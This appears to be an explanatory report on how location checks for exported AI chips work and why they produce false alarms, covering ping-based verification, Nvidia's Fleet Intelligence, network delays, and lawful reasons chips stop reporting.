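# False alarms, silent chips and alert triage in the location-based enforcement of AI chip export controls

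## How AI chips are tracked and what sets off an alert

AI chips are processors built to do the large amounts of arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), and the American company Nvidia is the best-known designer. In 2022 the United States introduced export controls that limit sales of top-end AI chips to China and certain other countries. Smugglers have often evaded them, as Tavenner describes in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, administers and enforces these controls.

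In early 2026, the Commerce Department loosened its rules for China by moving certain chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration greenlights Nvidia AI chip exports to China*. This allowed approved Chinese customers to buy Nvidia's H200, though Newsday noted that the more advanced Blackwell and Rubin chips remained excluded.

A Blackwell chip sold lawfully to a data center in Malaysia is not allowed to go on to Shanghai. Sending it there would be diversion, which is the movement or transfer of a controlled chip to a place or user that its export authorization does not allow. Location-based enforcement aims to catch diversion by checking, after the sale, whether a chip is still where it is supposed to be. A check that contradicts the chip's authorized location, or fails to confirm it, produces an alert. A false alarm is an alert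 about a chip that has not been diverted, and it takes time to identify.

### How a chip drops out of sight

Few AI chips go straight from designer to user. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes the sales channels. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia, some buy from companies that build the chips into servers, such as Dell, Lenovo or Super Micro, and others buy from resellers supplied by a few big distributors. The resellers are numerous, mostly small and spread around the world. Factories outside the United States make most of the chips that American companies sell abroad, so a diverted chip may never pass through an American port.

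Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what happens after a distributor or reseller sells their products on, unless they had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert them. They may not deliberately avoid finding out, and they must ask questions when a transaction shows warning signs. Foreign resellers are also liable under US law, but tracing a chip through a foreign company's records usually requires a foreign government's help.

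BIS holds license applications and export filings, which show the total a buyer has received over time but not what is in its building today. The agency requires inventory logs and twice-yearly reports from one class of pre-approved foreign data centers, but its general record-keeping rules don't require them. Otherwise, it relies on trade data, intelligence, industry tips, companies that report their own violations, and visits to customers' sites.

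Inspection visits can also fail. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's summary of the indictment, the scheme used dummy servers with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers to stand in for machines that had already left for China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm while inspectors were there. Stickers are easy to move between machines, which is a large part of the appeal of checks that require a response from the chip itself.

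### One location check, step by step

The method that most proposals favor is ping-based location verification, which some sources call delay-based. It limits where a chip can be by timing signals between the chip and servers at known places. These servers are known as landmarks. GPS would be more precise, but IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* points out that a forger can fake a GPS signal with about $200 of equipment, and that satellite signals may not reach the inside of a data center. A single ping-based check runs like this:

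1. Someone looks up the chip in a registry, a record of which chip should be where and in whose hands. IAPS suggests that an entry hold a unique identifier such as the serial number, the name of the company that bought the chip, and the site or country where it is deployed.
2. A landmark near the authorized site sends the chip a challenge, in practice a random number that nobody could have predicted, and starts a clock. The exchange can also begin at the other end: Avellar and Grunewald would have BIS ask exporters or users to start it.
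3. The chip signs the challenge with a secret cryptographic key unique to that chip and sends the result back. This is attestation, a signed proof of identity. Because the number was new, nobody can have prepared the answer in advance and stored it on a computer closer to the landmark.
4. The landmark stops the clock and converts the time into a distance. Light in optical fiber covers roughly 200 km in a millisecond, and the signal has to go out and come back, so the chip can be no more than about 100 km away for each millisecond of the round trip. A reply after 3 milliseconds puts the chip within 300 km.
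5. The verifier compares that circle, or the overlap of several circles from several landmarks, with the place in the registry.

The calculation in the fourth step gives only the chip's maximum distance from the landmark. A quick reply over ordinary lines means that the chip is near, because the signal had no time to come from farther away. A slow reply may come from a distant chip or from a nearby one whose traffic took a detour. A quick reply to the wrong landmark, such as one in another country, is therefore the clearest proof that a chip has moved, and is much stronger evidence than a slow reply to the right landmark.

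A check can have four results. It *confirms* the location if the chip's signature is valid and the timing shows that the chip must be near its authorized site. It *contradicts* the location if the timing shows that the chip can't be at its authorized site. The result is *inconclusive* if a valid reply arrives but the circle is wide enough to cover both permitted and forbidden territory. The fourth result is *no reply*, and the chip then counts as silent if it was due to report.

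A chip in a crate or a warehouse has no power or network connection, so the method cannot locate it between export and installation, and Avellar and Grunewald concede that a diversion during transit would go undetected. A registry therefore needs a date by which each chip should first report. Without one, the registry would either raise an alert for every new chip or never raise one for a chip stolen in transit.

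Everything except a confirmation is an alert, but the three kinds of alert carry very different information. IAPS describes chips as "behaving suspiciously" if they have never reported, if they have stopped reporting, if the system cannot estimate their location, or if they report an impossible one, such as the middle of an ocean. Only an impossible location is a positive sign that something is wrong. IAPS also counts a sudden change in a chip's usual reply time as a trigger, because the chip may have moved, but notes that a change in the data center's connections could also alter the reply time.

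### Moved, unauthorized or diverted

An alert can make it hard to separate three questions: whether the chip moved, whether the holder had permission to move it that way, and whether the chip ended up in a place or with a user that the export authorization rules out.

Suppose a cloud company runs data centers in Johor, Malaysia, and Osaka, Japan. Its authorization covers both, provided it reports any transfer. In March it ships a server with eight GPUs from Johor to Osaka, and nobody updates the registry. At the next check, a landmark in Osaka receives signed replies from the GPUs within 3 milliseconds, which means they are within 300 km of Osaka. But the registry still lists them in Johor, some 5,000 km away, so the mismatch triggers eight alerts.

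Each of these alerts correctly indicates that chips have moved. The timing measurements worked, the signatures were valid, and the chips are not at their registered location. The company was allowed to use the chips in Osaka but broke the reporting condition. No chips were diverted, so all eight alerts are false alarms by the definition above, even though no instrument made an error. A prompt entry in the registry would have prevented them, but more accurate timing measurements would not have.

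Enforcement is harder in the opposite case, when chips change hands without moving. A company in Johor could sell its servers to a forbidden buyer and leave them in the same racks, and every location check would still pass. Renting raises a similar problem. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on December 3, 2026, the chairman, Tim Scott, mentioned reports that Chinese developers were using advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Whether or not such rentals are legal, a location check can't detect them, because the chips have not moved.

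It therefore makes sense to treat an alert as a lead. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) used that word when he told Tavenner that location checks would flag chips outside their intended places for BIS to investigate. His team prefers ping-based checks because they cost less than inspections, but would keep inspections for following up on alerts. Avellar and Grunewald likewise want to use timing for initial detection, and video or site visits once an anomaly appears. The visits are the expensive step, and BIS has outdated technology and a small budget for its task. Avellar and Grunewald expect that even the $450 million the administration has requested for fiscal year 2027 would not be enough.

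### The vocabulary of false alarms

How much of that effort is wasted depends on a few quantities that are easy to confuse. The table below uses an invented example of 10,000 tracked chips, of which 100 are diverted.

| | Diverted | Not diverted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 80 | 198 | 278 |
| No alert | 20 | 9,702 | 9,722 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of all tracked chips that are diverted, here 100 out of 10,000, or 1%. The detection rate is the share of diverted chips that set off an alert, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of chips that have not been diverted but still set off an alert, here 198 out of 9,900, or 2%.

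Precision is the share of alerts that concern real diversion. In the table it is 80 out of 278, about 29%, so about 71% of alerts are false even though the false-alarm rate is 2%. The false-alarm rate is the share of innocent chips that trigger an alert, and there are so many innocent chips that 2% of them produce 198 false alerts. People often take a 2% false-alarm rate to mean that 98% of alerts are sound, which confuses it with precision.

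The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence. It is how many times more probable the evidence is if the chip was diverted than if it was not. For an alert in this table, it is 80% divided by 2%, or 40. The odds of diversion after the evidence equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio. The base rate gives odds of 100 to 9,900, or 1 to 99, before any alert. Multiplying by 40 gives odds of 40 to 99, which is again a probability of about 29%.

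It is useful to separate the likelihood ratio from the base rate because the ratio depends on the check and on how innocent and guilty holders behave, while the base rate depends on how much smuggling there is. If only one chip in a thousand were diverted, the same check with the same ratio of 40 would have a precision of about 4%.

Each kind of result also has its own likelihood ratio. A quick signed reply from a landmark in a forbidden country would be very rare among innocent chips, so its ratio should be high. Missed replies are common among innocent chips, so their ratio could be close to 1, in which case a missed reply would barely change the odds that a chip is in a forbidden country. The table combines all alerts into an average ratio that may not fit any of them.

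These figures can shift a good deal depending on the period and the unit used. A 2% false-alarm rate is tolerable per year but not per daily check. The company in Johor made one mistake that produced eight alerts, and a count by chip would wrongly treat these as eight separate pieces of evidence.

### What Nvidia has deployed

Nvidia already runs a monitoring system called Fleet Intelligence, which it introduced in 2025 as optional software for data center operators, mainly to track power use, temperature and faults. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, citing Reuters, reported that the software also had a location feature that could indicate which country a chip was in. Tom's Hardware pointed out that the software is of limited use against smugglers because operators can decline to install it. Nvidia made it generally available in May 2026, free of charge, according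 to Converge Digest (2026).

Fleet Intelligence will no longer be voluntary for some customers. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require it for "neoclouds", firms whose business is renting out GPUs, outside the United States. The stated purpose is to let customers verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress*, reports that Bloomberg sees this as a shift from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls. By Nvidia's count, the system covers more than 100,000 GPUs. For comparison, Tavenner cites one estimate that over 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025 alone.

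Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* tells the customer to install a small program, the agent, on each machine. The agent sends readings to a service that Nvidia hosts. According to Nvidia's setup instructions, the customer also provides a label called a "compute-zone" at enrollment, which the service uses to group machines by site. The site name on the dashboard is therefore the customer's own statement of where the machine is. Like the registry entry in the first step of a location check, it still needs to be checked against another source.

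Because the software agent runs on the customer's side, a report may also be missing simply because of a setting or a fault. The agent has an offline mode, in which it writes its data to local files (Nvidia, 2026). According to Nvidia's *Troubleshooting* page, most problems are expected to arise at the agent, and machines may differ by network and location.

Attestation is the part that Nvidia documents best. According to Nvidia's technical introduction to the service, the agent collects measurements from the GPU, which the chip signs with certificates stored on it. A remote Nvidia service compares them with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail, daily or on demand. This establishes that the chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its configuration, but not where the chip is, because attestation includes the signed reply described in the steps above but doesn't time it.

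Fleet Intelligence supports attestation only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. It monitors the older Hopper generation without attestation, including the H200, which the US government opened to approved buyers in China. The limit may come from Fleet Intelligence more than from the chips, because Avellar and Grunewald mention a working but rudimentary prototype of ping-based verification on the H100, another Hopper chip.

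How the location feature works is less clear. The technical introduction does not mention timing. Avellar and Grunewald say Nvidia's method uses communication delays to servers the company runs, and EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) also mentions server telemetry and communications latency. Neither account gives the delay at which a chip fails the check, or the number of missed reports that would count as silence. The number of alerts will depend largely on those settings.

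According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), the November announcement also left open when the neoclouds must comply, which chip generations the rule covers, what happens to a company that refuses, and whether BIS will see the data outside an audit. If BIS sees it only in audits, the customer will be the first to see most alerts, even though the customer may be responsible when chips really have been diverted.

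Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, did not fill these gaps in his written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3. *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026) mentions Fleet Intelligence in one sentence, which says that Nvidia developed and deployed it to help detect and prevent smuggling. It adds that "no company alone can stop smuggling". Huang was more direct under questioning, telling Scott that he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips inside, as Mollman reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026).

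## How network delays produce wrong or uncertain locations

Whether an honest chip triggers an alert in a ping-based check depends on how the verifier converts reply time into distance and how far the chip is from the nearest landmark and the nearest forbidden territory.

### From milliseconds to kilometers

The chip's greatest possible distance D from the landmark follows from the round-trip time T, in milliseconds, and the speed of light in fiber:

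D = (T / 2) × 200 km = T × 100 km

A reply after 5 ms puts the chip within 500 km of the landmark. The time the chip takes to sign the challenge counts as travel time, so each millisecond of signing adds 100 km to the radius. A reply that takes more than 200 ms gives no information about the chip's location, because no two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart.

The 200 km figure holds for ordinary fiber, but radio and laser links can be faster. IAPS's 2024 report considers using the speed of light in a vacuum instead, about 300 km per millisecond, which no signal can exceed. A chip that replies in 5 ms could then be up to 750 km away. But nearby chips often can't reply fast enough to pass this check. After some trials with real ping times, IAPS guessed that this might happen in more than half of cases. It calls these failures "false negatives" because the check failed to confirm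 a true location, but for an enforcement agency they are false alarms.

A single landmark places a computer somewhere inside a circle, and several landmarks narrow its location to the area where their circles overlap. *How to Catch when Proxies Lie* (Weinberg, Cho and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a computer within 500 km of Bourges in France, 500 km of Cromer in England and 800 km of Randers in Denmark. Each circle covers parts of several countries, but the overlap is roughly Belgium.

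Adding landmarks often does little to narrow the estimated location. When Weinberg and colleagues timed replies between test computers and 250 landmarks, most of the resulting circles were too large to shrink the overlap. The useful landmarks tended to be close to the target. Locating a target is hardest when all the landmarks are far away in the same direction. This could easily happen near China, because landmarks inside the country may not be safe to use. IAPS warns that the Chinese military could get physical access to them and take them over.

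### Why extra delay rarely proves that a chip has moved

When no one is tampering with the network, almost every problem on it makes replies arrive later. Queues build up at busy routers. Commercial arrangements between network operators can send traffic on detours. IAPS describes a packet from Moscow to New York that might travel 11,050 km to cover a distance of 7,500 km, passing through Stockholm twice. After a cable cut, traffic has to take a longer route. Firewalls can slow replies by inspecting them, or block them and make the chip silent.

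An overloaded server can also delay the reply. According to a later design note from IAPS, most GPUs can't run the exchange with the landmark themselves, so the server's CPU has to relay the messages. Weinberg and colleagues found that the machine at the end of the connection can greatly affect the measured time. When they timed replies in web browsers on one computer under two operating systems, a single round trip under Windows took about as long as two under Linux.

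Network noise "strictly adds (never subtracts) latency" (Kohls and Diaz, 2021, *VerLoc*), so a late reply enlarges the circle in which the chip might be, and the chip's true location is still inside it. Extra delay alone can therefore change an honest chip's result from confirmed to inconclusive, but not to contradicted.

IAPS used real ping times to work through an example in which a Japanese company buys a controlled chip and installs it in Tokyo, and the closest landmark is in Osaka. The average one-way time between the two cities was 4.665 ms, which places the chip within 933 km of Osaka, more than twice the actual distance of about 400 km. IAPS concluded that the chip could not plausibly be in China, since the nearest Chinese territory, where the borders of China, Russia and North Korea meet, is about 957 km from Osaka. Another quarter of a millisecond on the round trip would have extended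 the radius past the border and made the result inconclusive, even though the chip was in Tokyo.

In IAPS's second scenario, the company resells the chip to a forbidden buyer in Shanghai. The average one-way time to Osaka is now 24.24 ms, which gives a radius of 4,848 km. IAPS says only that China "cannot be ruled out". Tokyo is also well inside that circle, so the check does not contradict the registry even though the chip has been diverted. A chip still in Tokyo with a bad connection could produce the same reading.

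Only a quick reply to a landmark somewhere else would contradict the registry. Taipei is about 2,100 km from Tokyo, so a chip that answers a Taipei landmark in less than 21 ms can't be in Tokyo. A chip in Shanghai, only about 690 km from Taipei, could answer in 7 ms over a direct line, but lines in the region are often very indirect. IAPS gives an average round trip of about 356 ms between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly more than between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times farther from Seoul. A reply that slow could come from anywhere on Earth. Many diverted chips would therefore give inconclusive results, and an agency that pursued only contradictions would miss them.

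Chip holders can also falsify timing deliberately, by delaying replies or using unusually fast private lines. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* argues that an overly large possible area would "indicate suspicious behavior" and should lead companies to alert the authorities. IAPS is more cautious, and concedes that it would be very hard to tell whether tampering or the network caused a poor estimate. How suspicious a large area is should depend on how often chips in the same place produce one without tampering, and that rate varies enormously with geography.

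### Singapore and Hanoi

Suppose China is the only forbidden destination, and two authorized chips are each in the same city as their landmark. The check confirms that a chip is outside China if its reply arrives too quickly to have come from there. The limit is 1 ms for every 100 km between the landmark and the nearest point in China.

The nearest part of China to Singapore is the southern tip of Hainan, about 1,970 km away, excluding the reefs and small islands that China holds in the South China Sea. The limit for Singapore is therefore 19.7 ms. A chip across town might answer in 1 ms, which leaves 18.7 ms to spare. Hanoi is roughly 135 km from the Chinese border, so its limit is 1.35 ms, and the same 1 ms reply leaves only 0.35 ms.

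The following example uses real distances but invented assumptions about delay to show the effect on the false-alarm rate. Suppose random congestion adds an average of 2 ms to each reply, and the extra delay follows an exponential distribution, in which short delays are common and long ones increasingly rare. The probability that a single ping exceeds the limit is then e^(−m/2), where m is the margin in milliseconds.

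| Chip and landmark | Chinese location to exclude | Limit | One ping too slow | All 20 pings too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Southern Hainan, 1,970 km | 19.7 ms | 0.01% | Almost never |
| Hanoi | Nearest border, 135 km | 1.35 ms | 84% | 3% |
| Hanoi | Nanning, 325 km | 3.25 ms | 32% | Almost never |

The last column shows why verifiers send many pings and keep the fastest reply. Congestion can only add time, so the fastest reply has the least noise, and the check fails only if every ping is too slow. In Hanoi, the failure rate falls from 84% with one ping to about 3% with 20 (0.84²⁰). IAPS's design note suggests about 20 pings per measurement, and Kohls and Diaz used 200.

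The calculation treats each ping as an independent draw, which is reasonable for brief congestion but wrong for a detour. According to the design note, internet providers in places with less developed networks may route domestic traffic through points abroad. If traffic between two buildings in Hanoi goes through Hong Kong, about 870 km away, the ping and its reply each travel there and back. Those four trips take at least 17.4 ms, so all 20 pings will be late. A detour of the same length would leave a chip in Singapore just inside its limit.

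The same inconclusive result therefore means different things in the two cities. Suppose that a chip diverted to China always gives an inconclusive result. If 3% of honest chips in Hanoi also give one, the likelihood ratio is 1 divided by 0.03, or about 33. With a single ping, 84% of honest chips there give one, so the ratio falls to about 1.2 and the result is almost worthless as evidence. In Singapore it would be strong evidence, unless a known outage was slowing everyone's traffic at the time.

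In the last row of the table, the verifier rules out only Nanning, the nearest large Chinese city, instead of all of China, on the theory that smugglers need a proper data center. Weinberg and colleagues used similar reasoning when one of their computers could have been in either Chile or Argentina. They chose Chile because it had the only known data centers in the area. For Hanoi, ruling out only Nanning would remove nearly all the random false alarms, but it would miss a few servers hidden in a warehouse in a Chinese border town.

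If the authorization instead requires the chip to be in Singapore itself, the verifier also has to exclude Johor Bahru in Malaysia, about 20 km from the center of Singapore. The limit drops to 0.2 ms, which few ordinary connections can meet, so nearly every chip that really is in Singapore would give an inconclusive result.

More landmarks near borders would help if they shorten the route, and they are cheap. IAPS very tentatively estimates that a landmark server would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. It recommends connecting landmarks directly to data centers' fiber, with as little equipment as possible along the connection. For sites close to a border, the design note also suggests using authenticated satellite signals, such as Galileo's in Europe, though chip owners would have to install antennas.

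### How an honest chip can appear to be somewhere else

Protection against false contradictions depends on using a speed that real signals can't exceed. Many location methods give up some of that protection to get smaller circles, by using a lower speed based on measurements of how fast signals usually travel between landmarks. Weinberg and colleagues show one landmark whose calibrated speed was 93.5 km per millisecond, less than half the speed of light in fiber. At that speed, a 5 ms reply gives a radius of about 234 km instead of 500 km.

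This works as long as the network behaves as it did during calibration. If the lines near a landmark were congested then, the calibrated speed is too low. Once the congestion clears, a compliant chip's reply arrives sooner than it would have during calibration, and the circle may be too small to contain the chip. The calculation then gives the wrong location, or the circles do not overlap at all.

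IAPS's design note proposes a calibration curve that covers about 95% of the observed data points, so about 5% of measurements would give a circle that is too small. If ten landmarks each had a 5% chance of error, and the errors were independent, at least one circle would exclude the chip's true location in about 40% of checks. The note therefore favors a way of combining measurements that still works when some landmarks are wrong. Raising an alert whenever any one circle excluded the registered site would produce many false contradictions.

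Weinberg and colleagues tested four location methods on the computers of 40 volunteers and 150 paid participants, who had reported where their computers were. The simplest method used only the fastest reply for each landmark and assumed a maximum distance for each delay. Its predicted area included the true location for 90% of the computers. Two more elaborate methods also assumed a minimum distance, and their predicted areas missed the true location for about half of the computers. A fourth method, which modeled the average relationship between delay and distance, was off by more than 10,000 km half the time. Most participants used a browser-based tool that produced noisy measurements, which may have reduced the accuracy of the elaborate methods most, but measurements from a busy server could be noisy too.

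The researchers then fixed the simple method by drawing a second, larger circle around each landmark, based on the full speed of light in fiber, and discarding any calibrated circle that was inconsistent with the larger ones. This eliminated every remaining miss on the same set of computers. For export enforcement, this result suggests using calibrated speeds to rank leads and reserving "contradicted" for results that hold at the full speed of light in fiber.

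Other methods compute a single best-fit point instead of using circles. Kohls and Diaz's system, VerLoc, starts with a guess at a computer's location, then moves the guess until its distances to dozens of other computers match the distances implied by their ping times as closely as possible. This always produces a point, even when the fit is poor, and uneven delays can move the point across a border.

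In a simulation of 1,000 computers in fifteen European countries, with nobody cheating, VerLoc had a median error of 103 km and named the right country 92% of the time. An agency that treated every wrong country as a sign of diversion would have had about 80 false alarms from one round of checks. Small neighboring countries were the easiest to confuse, with a 21% chance of mistaking the Netherlands for Belgium.

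A test on 943 real servers in Europe gave a better median error of 60 km, but the mean was 178 km because a minority of the estimates were very far off. Some of that error may have come from the reference data, since the servers' operators had typed in the town names themselves. VerLoc also gives each result a confidence score. The median error was 256 km for the third of servers with low scores and 55 km for the rest.

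Alarms based on a change in a chip's usual delay can also go off when the chip hasn't moved. For example, if a chip in Singapore normally responds in 2 ms, and its owner switches to an internet provider that routes traffic less directly, the delay might rise to 12 ms. This would trigger the alarm, even though a 12 ms response means the chip is still within 1,200 km of the landmark and can't be in Hainan. Such an alarm is a reason to rerun the distance calculation, but it adds little information if the chip still passes.

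An error at the landmark can also cause false contradictions. If a verifier's records place a landmark in Seoul when it is really in Singapore, every correctly registered chip in Singapore that answers it within 2 ms will seem to be within 200 km of Seoul. Such errors are easy to make when the list of landmarks keeps changing. Weinberg and colleagues started with 207 usable landmarks, and during their experiment 12 went out of service and 61 new ones appeared. IAPS's design note suggests renting landmarks from cloud providers, so the verifier would also need to know if a provider moved one. A timer that recorded replies as faster than they were would have a similar effect. Both faults should be recognizable, because measurements from one landmark would contradict the records of many unrelated chips while measurements from other landmarks would not.

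### How accurate the checks are in practice

The largest of these experiments is also the closest to an enforcement check, because it tested companies' claims about where their equipment was. Weinberg and colleagues examined 2,269 proxy servers, which relay customers' internet traffic and make it seem to come from another country. Seven companies claimed to have these servers in 222 countries and territories. The researchers called a claim credible if the area where the server could be was entirely inside the claimed country, false if it was entirely outside, and uncertain if it was partly inside. Of the claims, 989 were credible, 638 were false and 642 were uncertain.

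The uncertain results are more relevant to AI chips than the many false claims, which reflect the habits of the proxy industry and don't indicate how many chips are diverted. The researchers used data center locations and network records to settle 353 uncertain cases, which reduced the uncertain share from about 44% to 28%. That share should be somewhat lower for AI chips because they can respond to landmarks directly, whereas the researchers had to send signals from Frankfurt through each proxy and subtract the travel time between Frankfurt and the proxy.

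A group of 20 servers was almost certainly in a single data center in Canada, but the calculation gave 20 different areas. Some of these extended into the United States, and no point was inside all of them. Each server had been timed against a different random selection of landmarks, some of which probably had worse connections than others. Eight GPUs in one machine could get different results for the same reason. If the verifier can establish that they share a machine, the fastest reply from any of them limits the location of all eight.

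The network conditions in these studies are out of date. Weinberg and colleagues began measuring in 2016, and Kohls and Diaz published in 2021. Neither study involved AI chips. Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of delay-based verification as high, but they give no error rate for the H100 prototype or the system Nvidia is developing.

The Foundation for American Innovation supports chip tracking, and its *The Chip Security Act* gives a median accuracy of about 60 miles (97 km), which it considers enough for "near perfect country-level accuracy". But VerLoc's simulation had a similar median error and placed about one computer in twelve in the wrong country. The median also doesn't show the size of the worst errors, which cause the false alarms.

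In 2026, CSET put the accuracy of ping-based verification at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, which would be enough for Hanoi in that best case. CSET's Feldgoise said in his interview with Tavenner that ping-based checks and physical inspections were the only methods his team found to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Scott Best of Rambus, which makes chip security technology, was more cautious, telling Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* that authenticated timing could establish, "to a limited degree", that a chip was in North America and not in northeast Asia.

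These estimates conflict less than they appear to, because accuracy depends heavily on the distance to the landmark and the quality of the line. But none of them is a false-alarm rate. To estimate one, an agency would need to measure the share of chips in permitted locations whose fastest reply exceeds the time limit, separately for each region and over enough months to include some outages. IAPS's design note says that accuracy in the permitted countries still "requires empirical validation". Nvidia or a large cloud company could do much of this by timing replies from chips in data centers whose locations are undisputed.

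## Lawful reasons a chip moves or stops reporting

Many false alarms would remain even if distance measurements were perfect, because owners ship, unplug, repair and scrap chips for ordinary reasons. In most of these cases the chip doesn't respond, and in others it responds from somewhere other than its registered location.

### From the factory to the rack

A new chip sends no location reports for its first weeks. It travels by air or sea, often already inside a server, and may wait in the warehouses of a distributor and a reseller. Until someone installs it, only paperwork shows where it is. Avellar and Grunewald list the documents an auditor could compare: the carrier's tracking data, the shipment's air waybill or bill of lading, and the warehouse's receiving reports and inventory logs. They warn that companies can forge documents, so tracking data from an independent carrier should count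 for more than a receipt the buyer wrote.

A chip's first reply may come from a country other than the one where the registry lists it. If a factory in Taiwan tests a server online before shipping it to Malaysia, a landmark in Taipei could receive a quick signed reply from a chip that the registry already lists in Malaysia, although nobody has diverted it. The registry can avoid this false alarm by listing the factory as the chip's location until the server ships.

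Chips may then spend months in storage. In November 2026, about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200s were in Hong Kong waiting to go to mainland China, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese firms, but Beijing was withholding permission for large imports. In August, Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* had reported that Beijing wanted buyers to keep most of their licensed chips off the mainland, and its headline added that Hong Kong "can't power them". Lack of power may explain part of the stockpile, but Reuters' sources attributed it to the withheld import approvals.

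Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took about 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, and the stockpile is larger than that. A rule requiring every chip to report within, for example, 90 days of export could flag much of such a stockpile at once. Exempting stored chips would also be risky. Reuters' sources said that small quantities of chips had reached the mainland through intermediaries and indirect routes, though it isn't clear whether those chips came from the stockpile or whether the shipments broke US rules. A registry entry of "in storage" is reliable only as of the last physical count.

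A data center that has its chips but is still waiting for a grid connection would produce much the same tracking data, with no reports for months and then thousands of first reports within a few days.

During installation, chips go online and offline as technicians switch racks on and off, rearrange the network and reinstall software. Faults can also go unnoticed for longer than they would once the system is in regular use. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, studied Delta, a supercomputer at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois. During Delta's test period, one GPU memory error persisted for 17 days because nobody was monitoring for it. Errors of that kind can leave a GPU inoperable, so a tracker might have received no reports from the chip for more than two weeks even though it hadn't moved.

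In normal use, a chip should answer every check, even when idle, as long as its machine is on and connected. Congestion may make the answer late. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication between GPUs, cites congestion slowdowns inside clusters lasting 72 minutes on average. Repeating an inconclusive check after a few hours is therefore better than repeating it after a few seconds.

### Repairs and replacements

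Most faults don't require anyone to remove a chip. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a cluster of 63 machines with 504 Nvidia B200 GPUs that the company Upstage was using to train a language model in late 2025. Lablup's software managed the cluster. For many faults, the GPU driver records a numbered code that indicates the remedy. Some faults need only a restart of the program, and the chip could keep answering a tracker throughout. Faults in the links between GPUs require a GPU reset. If the machine can no longer find a GPU, staff have to reboot the whole machine, and they replace the GPU if that doesn't help.

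Estimates of how often a restart alone fixes a failure differ widely. *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from interrupted training runs, cites 22.7% of failures in 19 large training jobs at ByteDance and 73% in a study of 256 GPUs. The other failures needed a reset, a repair or a replacement.

Physical replacement seems to be much rarer. Avellar and Grunewald give a rate of about 0.45% a year, based on the 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs that Cui and colleagues studied. In a fleet of 2,000 chips, that is about nine a year. But the rate rests on only six replacements in about 1,342 chip-years of operation. NCSA replaced four of 448 A100s in 895 days because they would no longer start, and two of 608 H100s in 146 days because of memory faults.

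With so few events, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.16% to 0.97% a year. The H100s' rate was 0.82%, more than twice the A100s' 0.36%, but two replacements are too few to establish a difference. An early version of the study reported average utilization of only 20% for the H100s, and chips that run at full load in a commercial cluster may wear out faster.

IBM's experience suggests a higher rate. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on keeping AI services running through hardware faults, cites IBM's figure of 2–5% hardware failures a month, many of which need repair by the vendor. That figure covers hardware failures in general, but if even a tenth of them required a new GPU, 2.4–6% of chips would need replacing each year, at least five times NCSA's rate.

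Records of failures of all kinds are more consistent with one another. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3, released in 2024, on up to 16,384 H100s. At the same rate, a fleet of 100,000 chips would have about 1,440 interruptions a month. Lablup recorded 17 failures in 55 days, which scales to about 1,860 a month. Both figures are below the bottom of IBM's range, which scales to 2,000. NCSA's replacement rate scales to only about 37 a month, so there may be 40 or 50 failures for every chip that staff replace.

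Many of these failures wouldn't silence a chip even briefly. A large training job needs thousands of GPUs to work in step, so one fault can stop the whole job while nearly all the chips can still respond. Lablup reproduces a breakdown of failures in ByteDance's clusters, in which 6.0% were unreachable machines, 5.7% were missing network cards, and 2.0% were GPUs that had dropped out of their machines. The other 86% would interrupt replies only if someone had to reset or reboot something. The share of silencing faults is higher in Lablup's own records, at four out of 17. Two were dropped-out GPUs, and two were unreachable machines, each of which would silence eight chips.

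Most of these silences are short. On Delta, returning a machine to service took an average of 0.88 hours for A100 machines and 2.2 hours for H100 machines. One case took 23 hours, including the time staff allowed for other jobs on the machine to finish. Cui and colleagues estimate that machines were unavailable 0.6–0.7% of the time, cautiously assuming that every critical error took a machine out of service. The 5,700 machine-hours they counted as lost amount to only about 0.2%. At these rates, GPU faults might prevent 200 to 700 chips in a fleet of 100,000 from responding to a single round of checks, and most of them would respond the next day.

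Faults at night and on weekends last longer. When operators restarted Lablup's training runs by hand, the median downtime was 3.3 hours and the longest was 53. A faulty machine can stay off even longer if spares have taken over its work and nobody is in a hurry to fix it.

### Chips that leave the site

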